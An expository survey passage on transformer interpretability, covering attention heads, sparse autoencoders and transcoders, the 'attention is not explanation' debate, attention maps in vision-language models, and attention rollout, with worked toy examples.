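# Attention-based interpretability and sparse-feature decomposition of transformers

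## Attention, the residual stream and sparse features

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Two families of methods try to explain how it produces its output. Attention-based interpretability examines the parts of the network that move information from one word to another, and explains an output by the earlier words those parts drew on. Sparse-feature decomposition examines the activations, which are long lists of numbers the network computes along the way, and rewrites each list as a sum of a few recognisable features from a large dictionary.

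### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector for each token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, using vectors of 512 numbers. The largest models now use vectors of tens of thousands of numbers.

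The vector at each position then goes through a stack of alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer lets each position use information from other positions. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons, and the original model has 2,048 per layer.

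Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

At any depth, the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, but the stream itself does no computing. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

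The residual stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because you could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and the model would behave identically. So there is little point in asking what coordinate 37 represents. If the stream holds anything interpretable, it lies along directions that researchers have to find. MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

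### One attention head

An attention layer runs several attention heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer). At each position j, a head takes the residual stream vector x_j and computes a query q_j = W_Q x_j, a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j, each of length d. The head then computes its output at a reading position i in three steps.

Score: s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

Weight: a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

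Output: o_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j

The attention score measures how well the query at i fits the key at j. Vaswani and colleagues divide it by √d because the dot product of two random vectors whose components have variance 1 has variance d. Without the division, vectors with many components would give scores so large that training would nearly stall. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so it sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The last step takes the weighted average of the values, and the output projection W_O maps it back to the width of the residual stream.

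*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Suppose the text had also mentioned a Bob and a park, and take a toy head, with invented numbers, that has d = 4 and reads from only three tokens. The query comes from the second "Aunt" and is (2, 1, 0, 0).

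| Key token | Key vector | Query · key | Score (÷ 2) | exp(score) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sally | (4, 1, 0, 0) | 9 | 4.5 | 90.0 | 0.971 |
| Bob | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.018 |
| park | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.011 |

The head's output at the second "Aunt" is therefore W_O applied to 0.971 v_Sally + 0.018 v_Bob + 0.011 v_park, which comes almost entirely from the value vector of "Sally".

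An attention score depends on one pair of positions, but the weight computed from it also depends on the other scores. If Bob's score rose to 4.5, the weight on "Sally" would drop to about 0.497 even though its score stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this limits any method that explains scores, because explaining why a head attended to one token may also require explaining why it attended less to the others.

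A head's attention pattern is the full table of its weights for every reading position in a text. People usually draw it as a heat map. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested that such patterns might make models easier to interpret, and gave examples in which heads seemed to follow the syntax of a sentence.

### Where to read and what to copy

The four matrices of a head only ever act in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

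s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d

o_i = Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. The QK circuit computes a score from two residual stream vectors, which determines where the head reads. The OV circuit takes the vector at the position being read and computes what the head adds at the position it writes to. Knowing one circuit is not enough to work out the other. For example, a head that attends to "Sally" might copy the name or only record that a name occurred there. The same rewriting shows that a layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, although programmers usually stack the heads and multiply once for speed.

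Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query-key matrix according to the positions of the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues note that attention scores in these models also reflect positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

The regrouped equations also show that attention is nonlinear only in how the weights a_ij depend on the inputs. The OV circuit is just a matrix, so once the weights are fixed, the output is a weighted sum of matrix products, which is linear in the inputs. Doubling the vector at one position then exactly doubles its contribution. In the example, doubling the residual stream vector at "Bob" with the attention pattern fixed raises Bob's contribution from 0.018 to 0.036 times the original v_Bob. If the pattern is recomputed, Bob's score rises to 1.0, its weight to 0.029 and its contribution to 0.058 times the original v_Bob.

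Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment: run a model twice, saving the attention patterns from the first run and imposing them on the second. In a model with no MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, which makes the model much easier to analyze. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze patterns in much larger models in *Circuit Tracing*, and they note that this accounts for the information that flowed between positions but not for why the model moved it.

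### Why single neurons are hard to read

The neuron is the obvious unit of explanation for the MLP layers. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, in a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

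The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In this literature, a feature is a direction in activation space meant to represent one recognisable property, such as "this token is a first name". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of "feature" but did not commit to any of them.

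"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that superposition can happen by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network represented only the two most important features, at right angles to each other, when features were usually active, but it represented more of them, with some interference, when features were rarely active.

Simple geometry shows why rarity matters. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle stand 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 registers at about 0.31 along each of its neighbours. Subtract 0.31 and apply a ReLU, and the false readings vanish. But if both neighbours of a silent feature are active together, it registers at 0.62, and the same correction leaves a false reading of 0.31. Superposition pays when such coincidences are rare. In large models the pressure to share space must be considerable: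 halfway up a 50-layer transformer, by the 2021 estimate of Elhage and colleagues, the neurons below outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one. (A related hypothesis, attention superposition, has attention behaviours spread over several heads.)

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two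 features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. A third explanation, proposed by Cammarata in 2026 and taken up in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), is that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that generalise across related patterns.

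The case against using neurons as units of analysis has also weakened. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects and found that about 200 MLP neurons account for the behaviour almost completely. This explanation is as compact as one built from learned features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are because they measured the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together.

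*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of learned features, while its weaker ones are a mixture. Neurons also miss narrow patterns. For 1,500 specific two-word phrases, the best-matching learned feature fired on the right phrase about 76% of the time, and the best-matching neuron almost never did. The claim that neurons are unreadable was too strong, but nobody has shown that neurons alone are enough.

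### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are overlapping directions, one can try to learn them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation x from a few active features out of a large dictionary. In the form that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

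f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f has one entry per feature, the strength at which that feature is active. Each column of W_dec is that feature's direction. So the rebuilt activation x̂ is a constant plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the feature strengths, pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Without the sparsity term the problem would have no useful answer, since endlessly many combinations of, say, 16,000 directions add up to the same 2,000 numbers.

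Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. Training does not specify what the features should mean. People or other language models label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. For instance, Kamath and colleagues found features for the name of an aunt or uncle on the token "Sally".

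An SAE's L0 is the average number of features active at once. He and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features and an L0 of 80 or 160. In most of these configurations, well over 99% of the features are inactive at any one position. Like many recent SAEs, theirs replace the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and they penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream, on MLP layers and on the outputs of attention layers.

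Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct activations perfectly. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) write the activation as x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the reconstruction and ε is the error. When researchers graph how features influence one another, they include ε as an error node, which can affect later features but is itself unexplained.

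A transcoder has the same two-step architecture as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input rather than reconstructing its own input. Its reconstruction term is therefore ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖². The transcoder can then replace the MLP layer.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders because SAE features on either side of an MLP layer connect through many neurons that respond differently to each text. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one text, and still not know whether English surnames would activate it too. The direct influence of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same position is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the text, times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, which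 depends only on the weights. Transcoder features were no less interpretable than SAE features in a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, where the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features.

### Testing an explanation

An explanation is plausible if it looks convincing to a person, and faithful if it matches what the model used. A heat map with a bright square on "Sally" is plausible, but it is faithful only if the model's answer depended on what the head copied from that position.

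Researchers usually test what a component does by intervening on it. In ablation, they remove its output and record what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many texts. Patching replaces the output with the same component's output on another input. Arora and colleagues work with pairs such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The parent", which takes "is". If patching a neuron's activation from the second text into the first moves the model towards "is", the neuron carries information about grammatical number, at least on that pair. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that a patch shows only what happens on one input.

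Faithfulness can then be measured. Arora et al. ablate everything outside the proposed explanation and measure how strongly the model still prefers the correct verb, on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the intact model. For an SAE, Kissane et al. replace the real activation with the reconstruction x̂ and measure how much of the damage from zero ablation this avoids. These checks matter because good reconstruction does not guarantee that the model will behave as it did before. He et al. found that doubling L0 hardly changed how much of the activations' variance their SAEs explained, but generally brought the language model's performance closer to the original.

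A further concern is that a transcoder may predict a layer's output correctly through a different mechanism from the one the layer uses. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits this concern to Chris Olah. Ameisen and colleagues check for it by changing the original model's activations along a feature's direction and comparing the effects with those their graph predicts. They found broad agreement, with some deviations.

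Attention-based methods start with which tokens the model attended to, and sparse-feature methods start with which properties it represented. Neither is enough to explain the Aunt Sally prompt. In the toy example, the attention weight of 0.971 identifies the token, but not which properties of "Sally" produced the high score or what the head copied. The first feature graph for the real prompt had a strong edge from "Sally" features to the output "Sally". Kamath and colleagues concede that this was not a useful explanation, because it did not show why the model attended to that token and not another. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) observes that feature circuits of that generation took the attention pattern as given.

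## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

The oldest attention-based explanation is a heat map of the weights, presented as the reason for an output. For example, it might be used to claim that a model called a film review negative because it attended to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*, and as far as they knew, nobody had formally done so before.

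### Correlated, shuffled and adversarial weights

Their models were simpler than transformers. An encoder turned each word into a vector, one attention layer gave each vector a weight, and a final layer made a prediction from the weighted average. The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, so the vector at one word can contain information about any other word. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news stories, tweets about drug reactions and hospital discharge summaries, as well as answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

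Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One measure they used is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. Another is leave-one-out, which is how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared the weights' ranking of words with each measure's ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated.

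For the BiLSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on IMDB film reviews, 0.20 on questions about CNN articles, and 0.08 to 0.13 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Leave-one-out gave similar figures. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more on average, though not on the sentence-pair task. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients as ground truth for importance, and they admit that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out.

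Attention weights that explain a prediction should also affect it, so moving attention to different words should change the output. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, without changing the encoder's vectors, and took the median change in the output. For many texts it was tiny, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while moving the predicted probability by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2 (about 0.69), and the search often got close to that maximum. In one negative review, the model had put its weight on "waste". Adversarial weights put it on "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

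The arithmetic of these classifiers shows how this can happen. With two classes, the prediction is

ŷ = σ(Σ_t a_t (θ · h_t))

where h_t is the encoder's vector at word t, a_t its attention weight, θ the final layer's weights, and σ a function that maps any number to a probability. Each word supplies a single number, θ · h_t, and the prediction depends only on their weighted average. Take a toy text of two words, "waste" and "was", with invented values of −5 and −4.6. The value for "was" is so negative because the BiLSTM has spread the bad news across the sentence. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a prediction of 0.007, and swapping them gives 0.010. The two heat maps look like opposites and the output has hardly moved.

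Now suppose the encoder processes each word separately, so that "was" has a value of 0. The same swap takes the prediction from 0.011 to 0.38. Jain and Wallace's results follow this pattern. With a simple feed-forward encoder that did not mix words, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on IMDB and 0.81 on the anaemia summaries. They suspected the problem was computing attention over vectors that any word might have influenced, then displaying the weights on the original words. Even with the BiLSTM, changing the weights did change the output for one kind of text, summaries of patients it classified as having diabetes, probably because a few words in the summary revealed the diagnosis.

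### Removing what the model attended to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the prediction, not whether they rank the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran the final classifier. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

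Removing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In the models that attend over sentences, between 84% and 90% of decisions stayed the same whichever vector was removed. Redundancy explains some of this stability, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

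Serrano and Smith removed vectors in ranked order, from the top, until the model's decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight worked better than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight worked better still. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Many decisions flipped only after most of the vectors had been removed, and an explanation that needs hundreds of words is hard to use even if it is correct.

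Decisions flipped much sooner when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did. Two separate experiments therefore suggest that heat maps are misleading mainly because the encoder mixes words before the attention layer.

### The reply

In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but challenged the adversarial ones on two grounds.

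The first is that the model computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with everything else. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for replacements on each text separately, so they never showed that any trained model would produce them. A typical IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights for a single prediction, and with that much freedom it would be surprising if it had failed.

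The other objection is that a heat map may be *an* explanation without being the only one, so finding a second does not refute the first. Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection. They held that if several explanations are plausible, the model should highlight all of them, though they allowed that someone might settle for a sufficient one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran their own tests, on the binary classification tasks. To check that the models needed attention, they trained a version whose weights stayed uniform. On the two news datasets it did about as well as the original (F1, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News). They dropped those datasets, because one cannot learn about attention in general by shuffling the weights of a model that does not need it. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary with the starting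 point alone. For diabetes summaries in the negative class, the weights varied a lot, which makes the adversarial weights there less impressive.

Next they trained whole adversarial models. For each text, the training loss was

change in prediction − λ × KL(new weights ‖ original weights)

where KL is a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Such a model has to imitate the original's predictions while attending elsewhere, and it has to do so with one set of parameters for all texts. To judge whether the new weights were as good as the old, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them as a fixed guide for a simple word-by-word classifier that sees no context. The table gives F1 scores, with λ = 0.001 for the adversaries.

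| Dataset | LSTM, trained attention | LSTM, uniform weights | LSTM, adversarial attention | Word classifier, uniform guide | Word classifier, trained LSTM's weights | Word classifier, adversary's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
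| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The word classifier performs well on every dataset when given the original LSTM's weights, and better than with the weights it learned itself. It performs poorly with the adversary's weights except on anaemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original. So ordinary trained weights mark words that are useful for the task, even to a different model.

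The IMDB row can also be read as evidence against attention. The adversarial LSTM classifies reviews as well as the original (0.905 against 0.902), yet its heat map is a worse guide to the words than no heat map (0.700 against 0.863). An accurate model can therefore have a misleading attention map, and nobody could tell from its accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial attention exists for some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation. But they rejected the general verdict that attention is not explanation, because whether it explains depends on the task, the model, and whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

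I think both sides' main results stand, since they answer different questions. Ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words, but the weights do not reliably rank words by their effect on the output, and they become less reliable as the encoder mixes the words together more. The task also matters. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) cites a finding that the weights were essential to explaining models that compare a pair of texts, even though random weights did little harm on other tasks.

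### From recurrent models to transformers

None of these figures transfers directly to transformers. The recurrent classifiers had one attention layer, or two in some of Serrano and Smith's models, and the tested weights fed almost directly into the output. A transformer has many heads in each of many layers, and the residual stream carries information past all of them. Anyone who draws a heat map must pick a head or average over several, and the 2019 dispute provides no basis for choosing.

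The reason for the failures does apply to transformers, which mix information from different words at least as thoroughly as a BiLSTM does. From the second layer on, the vector at each position already contains whatever earlier heads moved there. A head that attends to the position of "Sally" may be reading the name, or something about the aunt that an earlier layer stored there.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave direct evidence by examining a fault that earlier tests had missed. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. If a restaurant review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", a model that predicts "negative" may attend to both phrases, and the heat map will show both as reasons for the prediction.

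Their polarity test takes the input x* with the largest explanation weight, removes it, and computes

ΔC = (confidence with x*) − (confidence without x*)

for the model's original answer. If the weight is positive but ΔC is negative, the supposed reason was holding the answer back, and the test counts a violation. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing an input, because any one of them can create text or images unlike those the model saw in training. They tested LSTMs and convolutional networks on text, and four models that answer questions about images, two of them transformers (VisualBERT and LXMERT).

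| Explanation | Violations, non-transformer models | Violations, transformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | not applicable | 21.2% |

In the transformers, the input with the most attention in the last layer counted against the answer almost as often as a random input did. The weights still helped identify which inputs mattered. Removing highly attended inputs lowered the transformers' confidence by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for random ones. An attention heat map for these models was therefore of some use for finding inputs to examine, but of almost no use for showing which inputs supported the answer.

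Liu and colleagues say that multiplying each weight by its gradient helps because the gradient has a sign, but their ablation suggests that the gradient's size matters too. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had 31% violations and attention times gradient had 2%. Keeping only the gradient's sign gave 16%, and keeping only its size gave 15%. On the other two datasets in the comparison, size alone did better than sign alone. Much of the gain must come from picking a different top word, one to which the output is sensitive. Almost every method had more violations in deeper networks, which suggests that they may do worse on larger models, although both of the transformers tested are small by current standards.

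### Attention maps over images

By 2026 much of the testing had moved to vision-language models. These models cut an image into patches, turn the patches into tokens and answer questions about them in text, so their attention can be shown as a heat map over the image. Images suit removal tests because researchers can grey out a region and repeat the question. The results may not hold for text, where deleting a word can break a sentence's grammar.

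*AnswerMap* (2026) uses two fairly demanding tests. In the agreement test, the model points at an object, and the score is the probability that the map ranks the chosen cell above a random one, so 0.5 is chance. On Qwen3-VL-4B, attention scored 0.38 on one standard dataset, even at the best of the model's 36 layers. Much of the attention weight was on attention sinks, tokens that draw attention whatever the question. The deletion test greys out the top eighth of the map and counts how many correct answers change.

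| Map | Agreement | Answers changed, reading text in images | Answers changed, objects and relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The winning map comes from showing the model one strip of the image at a time and asking whether the object is there. That gives it an advantage on agreement, because the model answers much the same question in the pointing task. The deletion test is fairer. The paper's conclusion that attention fails both tests is too harsh. On questions about text in images, deleting the attended region changed answers more than twice as often as deleting a random one. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, attention scored 0.634 for agreement, the best of the rival methods run on that model.

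Song and colleagues examine such uneven results in a 2026 paper, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary, faithfulness varies from input to input, and often no attended region is necessary on its own. Serrano and Smith's documents were similarly redundant, in that removing the most attended sentence seldom changed the decision. If deleting a region does not change the prediction, the model may have ignored that region, or it may have used it but had enough evidence elsewhere.

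*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) trains a model with a visual grounder, a component whose attention picks out image regions. Masking those regions cut accuracy on V\* Bench, a visual search benchmark, from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. *NAS-PO* (2026) adds terms to reinforcement learning that reward useful visual attention. Removing the most attended 15% of image patches then changed the model's answer more often than removing the least attended 15%. The difference in rates was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but without those terms. Attention seems to be a more faithful guide when training encourages it to be. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that faithfulness is a property of a particular trained model, not of attention in general.

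A wrong map matters more in medicine. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applies three checks to heat maps from medical vision-language models. The map must overlap the marked abnormality better than it overlaps shifted or random boxes, it must match outlines drawn by radiologists, and covering the areas it highlights must change the model's output. Every vision-language model failed at least one check, while classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three.

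A heat map is also poor evidence that an answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tried to predict correctness from how sharp or scattered the attention was, but these features explained at most 8% of the variance, even with the most influential heads. Yet masking the most attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, so the models did use what they attended to. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), trained classifiers on 11 attention features to tell right answers from wrong ones, and their accuracy was 52–55%, close to guessing. A deeper classifier fitted to one architecture found some signal, scoring 0.725 where 0.5 is chance. Part of the reason, according to *Seeing but Not Believing*, is that deeper layers often attend to the correct evidence even when the model answers wrongly.

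### Choosing heads before drawing the map

Most of these maps average over heads, and some of their disappointing results may come from averaging a few heads that matter with hundreds that do not. Several groups now choose the heads first. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) uses attention weights to shortlist heads, ranking them by how strongly they attend from the answer to the target region, and then masks the top-ranked ones to test whether the model needs them. In four models, masking these heads hurt object localization far more than masking random heads did.

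Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, rank heads by estimated effect instead. For each word the model generates, they want to know how far the word's logit, read off at the head's own layer, would fall if the head could not attend to a set R of image patches. Running the model again for every head would be slow, so they estimate the fall from gradients:

fall ≈ Σ_{j in R} a_j (G_j − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ_{j in R} a_j)

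Here a_j is the head's weight on patch j, G_j is the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight, and Ḡ is the attention-weighted average of these gradients over everything the head attends to. Subtracting Ḡ accounts for a blocked head moving its attention elsewhere.

Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on one patch and 0.4 on a text token. If the gradients are 2 and 0, then Ḡ is 1.2 and blocking the patch lowers the output by 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1.2. If both gradients are 2, blocking the patch has no effect, although the heat map is the same. As in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM, the weight in this second case could go to either position without changing the output.

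WISH scores each head on the image patches estimated to help predict the word, and keeps the heads above the point where the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one caption by LLaVA-1.5, that left 71 of 1,024 heads. The final map combines those heads' gradients, not their attention weights. Wahba and colleagues found that blocking the selected heads' attention to the image made the words harder to predict than blocking heads chosen by any of five other criteria did.

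They also tested the maps on six vision-language models by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with the dataset's average colour and measuring how much less probable the target words became. On Qwen3-VL, raw attention scored 0.18 for naming objects in ImageNet photographs and WISH scored 1.03. The gap is much smaller on some other tasks. When GLM-4.6V answered questions about images, raw attention scored 1.09, WISH scored 1.11, and Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, scored 1.32. WISH won 40 of 48 comparisons with the two most recent competing methods.

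Its maps also usually cover the named object better, but that is weaker evidence. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured how much each image token in CLIP, a widely used vision model, affected the output and how much it overlapped the object. The correlation between the two was 0.062 over 100 samples. The study is small, but it means that a map can cover the object and still miss what the model used. A map can also highlight an object before the model names it. In WISH's captions, the map for "a" in "a horse" already highlights the horse.

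## Weighting attention by what it carries, and tracing it through layers

An attention weight does not show how much information a head copies from a position or, in later layers, which original word that information came from. The first limitation is serious in practice because large language models put most of their attention on a token that usually contributes little.

### Multiplying weights by vector lengths

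Position j contributes a_ij f(x_j) to a head's output, where a_ij is its attention weight and f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j is its transformed vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the contribution by the length of this product, a_ij ‖f(x_j)‖. To illustrate, we can give invented lengths to the three transformed vectors of the toy head from the Aunt Sally example.

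| Token | Weight | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sally | 0.971 | 0.1 | 0.097 |
| Bob | 0.018 | 10 | 0.18 |
| park | 0.011 | 1 | 0.011 |

A heat map of the weights would put "Sally" far ahead, but "Bob" contributes nearly twice as much.

Real lengths usually vary less than this. In BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, their standard deviation within a head averaged 22% of the mean. But the variation follows a pattern. BERT's input has a separator token after each passage, and earlier studies had found that this token gets very large weights, although changing them hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's weight and its vector length, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator's large weights therefore fell on short vectors, so the heads copied little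 from it. Rarer words also had longer vectors (correlation 0.75), while the weights hardly depended on word frequency (0.06).

Translation lets us check weights and contributions against human judgement, because people have marked which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer of a German-to-English transformer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8%, while choosing the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

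A vector's length does not indicate its direction. If two positions contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each scores 3, but they sum to zero. A long vector may also lower the logit of the answer, or point in a direction that no later layer uses. The measure also covers only one attention layer, so it leaves out the MLPs and cannot trace the contents of x_j back to the original words.

### Rollout and flow

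Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Attention rollout treats the vector at each position as a mixture of the input tokens, which every layer mixes again. Let W_l be the attention pattern of layer l, averaged over its heads. Rollout averages it with the identity matrix I, to account for what the residual stream carries straight through, and multiplies the results:

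A_l = ½ W_l + ½ I

R = A_L A_(L−1) … A_1

Row i of R gives each input token's share of the final vector at position i. Here is a case with two layers and two tokens.

| Matrix | Row for position 1 | Row for position 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W_1 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| A_1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| W_2 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| A_2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| R = A_2 A_1 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.36, 0.64) |

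In layer 2, position 2 puts 0.8 of its attention on position 1. Rollout gives token 1 a weight of only 0.36 (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2), because half of the vector at position 2 was already there before that layer, and because position 1 had already taken in some of token 2.

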